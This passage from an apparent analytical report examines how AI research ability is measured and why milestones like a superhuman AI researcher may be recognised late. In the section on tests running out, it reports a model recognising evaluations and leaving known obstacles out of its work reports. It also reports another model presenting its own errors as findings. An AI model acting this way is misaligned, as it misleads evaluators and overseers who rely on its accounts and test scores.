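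Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI with web access classify 540 of the models' official submissions as tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of published parts, modifications of a published part, or inventions. It found no inventions, and none among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, with 20% tuned versions, 72% combinations and 8% modifications. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether AI or humans would do so first with more time.

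When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, so that the model had to build its own measure of progress, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts weren't tested on the harder version, so their performance might have dropped as much. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123. Making Opus 5 think longer between experiments raised its multiplier by an estimated 38%, also with a wide margin of error. AI might therefore be further ahead if both sides had the same budget.

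Epoch AI's staff have tested AI models on whole pieces of work instead of isolated skills. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks from the institute's own work, such as drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, but say they would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that the newer models also fell short of the employee standard in the November round.

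That standard is far below the level of the best researcher in the field, so failing it on research tasks is good evidence that no SAR existed in November. Failing the graphic design task isn't evidence of this, because a SAR needn't draw well. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. This keeps the test difficult, but the average score then covers only what AI still does badly. If Epoch continued to remove mastered tasks, models could keep failing the test while Epoch handed most of its work over to them.

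### When the tests run out

Other tests become too easy. In May 2026 METR warned that the tasks behind its time horizons couldn't give reliable readings above 16 hours. Kokotajlo requires an AC to have a one-year horizon, roughly 2,000 working hours, which is 125 times as long. Reaching it would take seven doublings, or more than two years at a doubling every four months. Lifland requires 125 years, which is another seven doublings. Unless METR builds much longer tasks, the measure that both forecasters used to date the AC will stop giving reliable readings long before an AC arrives. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

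Longer tasks would be expensive. To compare AI with people on projects that last a year, METR would have to pay several experts for a year each, and by the time they finished, the AI models would be a year old.

AIs' behaviour during tests can also make their abilities harder to judge. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety report on its November models, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor. The new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. An evaluator who relies on an AI's own account of a long project could therefore overrate the result, and an AI that behaves differently under test could score too high or too low.

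### Predicting results in advance

A researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it, so skill at prediction should save compute. AI and human predictions can also be scored against the experiment's results, so comparing them doesn't require a human judge as good as the AI.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can read descriptions of two research ideas and predict which will work better on a set of benchmarks. The leading models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. The paper concludes that the right training or prompting is needed to bring out the ability. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this, finding that cheap models trained on records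 from public leaderboards matched or beat the leading general ones. A poor score from a model not trained for this task is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks the skill.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier experiments in the same run. They measured each error relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. A perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

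A test above the human range needs a maximum score that doesn't depend on human ability, and this scale has one. But Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with simple rules and the noise, not with people, so the scale doesn't show where the best human would score. An AI that scores 50% might be better than every living researcher or worse than most of them.

Someone can also forecast experiments correctly without being good at choosing which ones are worth running. Kanke tested both skills together. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small, cheap follow-up experiments in batches of five. They forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set themselves, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. A separate AI then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

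The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents' top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that their top choice was better than the experiment they wrote down first. The agents' forecasts beat a base rate, but they were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. So the agents could produce good experiments, but their reading and searching added little to their judgement of which ones were good.

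The study also shows that a tally of correct predictions would favour cautious researchers, because forecasters choose their own thresholds. Four agents proposed the same test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random ones, and all four results supported the idea. Three agents had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and were right, while the fourth had predicted at least 8 and was wrong. Across the study, predictions came true in 25% of sound experiments from OpenAI's two larger models and in 52% of those from Anthropic's two, largely because OpenAI's models set stricter conditions.

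On one paper, every agent and team built from the four larger models wrote down the same experiment first. This is a small piece of evidence that a workforce of near-identical AIs would share the same blind spots. A contest between one AI and one person can't reveal that weakness, because it appears only when thousands of copies do the research.

### Expert review of finished work

Expert review of an AI's work is the most familiar kind of test, and it covers the parts of research that have no score. The stage at which experts review the work matters. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas written by either an AI or a human expert. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after they were carried out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how much the scores changed.

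| Criterion | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The effectiveness score for the AI ideas fell from 6.00 at the proposal stage to 4.13 once the projects were finished, while the score for the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. Experts who had reviewed only the proposals would have concluded that AI was ahead, but it was slightly behind on the finished projects, though that difference isn't statistically significant. The AI ideas came from models that are now well over a year old, so the result no longer shows how good AI's ideas are. It does show that human experts can badly misjudge proposals that sound good, and newer models may be even better at writing such proposals.

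In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors, who were best placed to judge the finished work, rejected both results. There were only two cases, and authors may be hard on a rival treatment of their own question. But according to Kanke, the study found that the agents were poor at judging when they had enough evidence, and the same fault appears elsewhere.

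In TasteVal, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Such errors are serious for a would-be SAR because each wrong conclusion misdirects later experiments. But they may be fairly easy to train away, since a developer can check whether an agent repeated its runs.

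If AI produces research in bulk, human reviewers will be in short supply, and AI reviewers are not yet a good replacement. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with experts. Kanke cites another study in which AI judges were strongly biased towards approving proposals. Human experts' preferences are no better established as a standard, since they also failed on the proposals in the execution study.

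### Work that the judges can't recognise

Every test that relies on human opinion becomes less reliable once AI exceeds the human range. *IdeaTaste* (2026), for example, compares the research choices of AI agents with those of human research communities in four areas, including world models and code generation. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities. They could find the directions a community was working on, but they were much worse at turning these into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue.

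That is probably a fair criticism of current models. But an AI with better taste than the whole community would also choose different approaches and get a low score, so the standard can identify an AI that has caught up with people but not one that has overtaken them. A panel of experts has the same trouble judging a single proposal, because a brilliant idea that no expert would have had can look exactly like a bad one.

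In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. The result was clear within hours. The equivalent test in research is to let the AI carry out its idea and see the results, which can take months or years.

A single success wouldn't be enough either, because luck plays a large part. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in 20 of the best researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and that an AI's experiments do so twice as often. An observer would need about 220 experiments from each to show that the difference is at least twice its standard error. If the AI's experiments succeeded ten times as often, about ten from each would usually be enough. A company that could run ten large experiments a month for each would need nearly two years in the first case and one month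 in the second.

A SAR only has to match the best human researcher, so it is the hardest milestone to confirm by results. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), with more than ten times the top researcher's taste, would be much easier to recognise. Observers might therefore not notice that AI had matched the best researcher until it was already far ahead. Contests with set problems and forecasts of given experiments also don't test the ability to choose problems, which is the part of the job with the slowest feedback.

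### Late and disputed milestones

None of this evidence suggests that a SAR existed by November 2026, and most of it suggests that an AC didn't either. OpenAI's agents failed three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code for serving models, and even the company's heaviest AI users still supervised the AI. The evidence on research taste is less clear, because AI is ahead where problems are well defined and feedback is quick. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master coding before it mastered choosing experiments. If TasteVal's results carry over to real research, AI may be superhuman at the experimental part of taste before coding is fully automated, so the AC and SAR would arrive closer together.

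Recognising a milestone late matters most if takeoff is fast. By the medians in *AI 2027*, artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives about five and a half months after a SAR, so if outsiders took six months to agree that a SAR existed, ASI would already have arrived. Lifland's median time from AC to ASI is two years, and a six-month delay in recognising the AC would take up a quarter of it. In his model's median simulation, where the same step takes five years, the delay would take up a tenth. Any law or company policy that takes effect when AI reaches a given milestone could therefore start late, or even after ASI has arrived.

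The company developing the AI would know first, but its announcements follow its own definitions. In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier. A forecaster who dates the milestone by a public release could be months behind the company's own research.

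Disputes also make a forecast harder to check. Kokotajlo's median forecast was a year and a half from AC to ASI. If experts disagreed by a year about when the AC had arrived, they would disagree by a year about when the forecast had failed. Small differences in measurement are enough to cause a disagreement that large. Even for the present, which is the easiest date to measure, one estimate of uplift is 1.33 and another is 2. In Kwa's model, that difference is worth a bit more than a year of progress towards 99% automation, using the middle of his range for how fast automation responds to better AI and the growth he assumed for early 2026.

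Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast AI is improving instead of waiting for a milestone. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026. This raised the probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

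They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI's skill at choosing problems improves as fast as its skill at designing experiments, and that the trend since December 2025 continues. Kanke's agents ranked their proposals no better than the order in which they wrote them, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption. Testing that assumption would require the same kind of study over several generations of models, with human researchers ranking the same proposals and every experiment being run, including those that both the humans and the AI ranked last.
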